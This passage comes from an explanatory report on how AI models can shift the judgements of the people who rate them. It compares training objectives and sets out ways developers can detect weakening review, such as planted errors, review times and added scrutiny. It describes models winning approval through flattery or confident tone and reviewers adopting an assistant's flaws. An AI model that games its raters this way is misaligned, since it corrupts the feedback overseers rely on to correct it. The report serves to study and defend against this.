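| Constrained real-time reward | The current judgement, provided the system doesn't change its natural course | Often only inaction meets the condition |
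| Myopic reward | The current judgement of the next step alone | Some influence, such as clickbait, pays at once |
| Privileged reward | One judgement that the developer considers correct | The developer has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every judgement the person could come to hold | Often only inaction satisfies all of them |

They see standard reinforcement learning from human feedback as closest to the final-reward objective, because raters judge an answer after reading it and may already have been swayed by its flattery or confident tone. The initial-reward objective resembles training on saved judgements. Retraining may not free someone such a system has locked in. If Bob already believes the conspiracy theories when the developer first asks him, the system keeps him believing them, and he gives the same answer when the developer asks again.

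The "natural shifts" objective uses the uninfluenced baseline, and it would be unsafe even with a perfect estimate of that baseline. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life if he had it. Left alone, he never pursues poetry, so in the baseline he still judges it to be the better life. A system that optimizes for this judgement pushes him to become a poet and keeps him at it even though he is miserable.

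ParetoUD requires that the person would rate the system's behaviour at least as highly as its absence under every judgement they might come to hold. Among the options that pass, it picks one that no other option beats under all of those judgements. Suppose an assistant explains the security risks in each code change. If reviewers would rate the explanations +2 now and +5 after a year's use, the explanations pass. Soothing summaries that reviewers would rate −1 now and +4 after a year fail because of the current rating. The rule is cautious enough to also exclude lessons that people resent at first and value later.

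### The case against trusting the earlier judgement

Reviewers sometimes learn from the model, and an uninfluenced baseline leaves out what they learned. If an assistant has taught its reviewers that a common function is insecure, the baseline would reflect their earlier judgment and still approve code that uses it. Training on the baseline would then bring back a mistake that the reviewers had corrected. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends this worry to whole societies, arguing that systems with fixed targets could anchor users to values that are becoming obsolete. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) holds that AI influence on people's preferences is unavoidable, and that researchers should ask which forms of it are acceptable and how to limit them.

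The earlier judgement is also not a fully stable baseline. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The 404 participants in the analysis completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks, with six choices repeated throughout. Although they saw no AI's opinion, they changed their answer to a repeated choice 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was difficult. Some participants came to rely on fewer factors as the sessions went on, while others seemed to vary at random.

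Keswani and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow changes in judgement that come from reflection and ignore those that come from tiredness or distraction. But a record of choices alone often doesn't show which kind of change occurred, and they leave open whether the earlier judgement, the later one or neither should count.

In a retraining loop, different verdicts on the same saved outputs aren't enough to show that the model has influenced its reviewers. The direction of the changes helps distinguish influence from noise. Suppose reviewers reverse 100 verdicts on borderline cases. If 50 move towards the model's usual style and 50 move away from it, noise is a good explanation. If 90 move towards it, noise is a poor explanation, though a change in the wider profession could have the same effect.

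The objection shows that the baseline makes a bad training target, but a developer can still use it to see where judgements have moved. The baseline doesn't settle whether the change is an improvement. For much technical work, though, that question has a factual answer. If the assistant teaches reviewers well, they should get better at finding errors, including the assistant's own. Suppose reviewers caught 60% of security flaws before they used the assistant. If they later catch 80%, regardless of who wrote the code, they have learned something useful. If they catch 80% in their colleagues' code but only 20% of the flaws that the assistant tends to produce, they have also adopted its errors, which an average over all code would hide.

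Good influence is harder to tell from bad on questions that no fact can settle, such as how blunt an assistant should be. Carroll and colleagues suggest that letting people express preferences about being influenced may help, since someone could then welcome a tutor's influence and refuse an advertiser's. But an overseer can come to endorse the influence that changed them, so these preferences are open to the same problem. Carroll and colleagues think some choice about values is unavoidable, but they are cautiously optimistic that AI systems can make acceptable trade-offs, because people manage to help one another without a complete theory of whose wishes count.

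### Signs that need outside information

A developer can look for a stable point where feedback no longer tracks quality without reconstructing the baseline. Mitchell and colleagues list several signs of weakening review, but most of them require something that ordinary feedback doesn't contain, such as a known error or a deliberate change in how people work.

Planted errors, like the dangerous command in Anthropic's test, are the most direct check. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving reviewers who miss one a break, a change of task or retraining. Even with 100 planted errors, a modest decline in the catch rate would be hard to see, because if reviewers catch 17, the margin of error is about 7 points either way. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the plants. A more basic limitation is that somebody has to know about an error to plant it. If everyone at a company has come to accept a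 flaw that the assistant often produces, nobody there will think to test for it.

Review time is easier to collect. If reviewers used to spend six minutes on a change and now spend two, while still approving 90%, they may have stopped reading. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest checking whether reviewers take longer over more complex work, whether they disagree with the agent less often over time, and whether they still ask for more information when the stakes rise. But reviewers also get faster with practice, and they have less to object to when the model improves.

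Steady review time also doesn't prove that the review is sound. The evaluators whom Wen and colleagues studied used their full three minutes on each question and still approved more wrong answers after the model's training. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that Goodhart's law applies to it too. A reviewer who knows that the company times reviews can leave the window open longer without reading more carefully.

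Reviewers can also record their own verdict before they see the agent's recommendation. This prevents the recommendation from anchoring them and leaves a record of how often they would have disagreed. It doesn't undo the effects of earlier exposure to the AI, since in the experiments with faces even people's first answers drifted towards the AI's bias.

Outcomes such as bugs and security incidents come closest to measuring true quality, but they arrive late. Cursor retrains its Composer model about every five hours, so a bug that surfaces three months after its code was approved appears more than 400 rounds later. Some flaws never surface, and some work, such as career advice, has no clearly traceable outcome. A slow second review of past decisions gives an answer sooner than outcomes do, but reviewers who share the model's errors will miss them again.

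Temporarily increasing scrutiny tests whether the feedback depends on overseers not checking closely. The developer has overseers check more of a random sample of outputs than usual and sees whether the order of the approval rates changes. The next table uses the approval rates from the two-stable-point example and adds a case in which overseers have come to accept the flaw, so that a careful check approves 90% of the unsound code too.

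| Share of code checked | Sound code approved | Unsound code approved, overseers recognise the flaw | Unsound code approved, overseers have adopted the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (usual) | 80.5% | 86% | 90% |
| 10% | 81% | 82% | 90% |
| 20% | 82% | 74% | 90% |
| 100% | 90% | 10% | 90% |

If overseers can still recognise the flaw, checking 20% of the code puts sound code ahead in approval, and the developer learns that the usual feedback had been rewarding unsound code. Checking 10% leaves unsound code ahead but cuts its lead from 5.5 points to 1. Developers should therefore track changes in the approval gap as well as which kind of code wins. As with the extra checks in the earlier example, the test works only while the model still produces some sound code.

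If overseers have adopted the flaw, even a full check leaves both kinds of code at 90%. The developer would see the sound code catch up slightly as checking increased and might conclude that the two were equally good. To find the flaw, the developer needs a standard independent of these overseers, such as an automatic test of what the code must do, or reviewers who learned the work elsewhere. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI, so that somebody in the organisation still understands it well enough to judge. This would preserve part of an independent standard, though people who have already adopted the model's errors may repeat them when they work alone.
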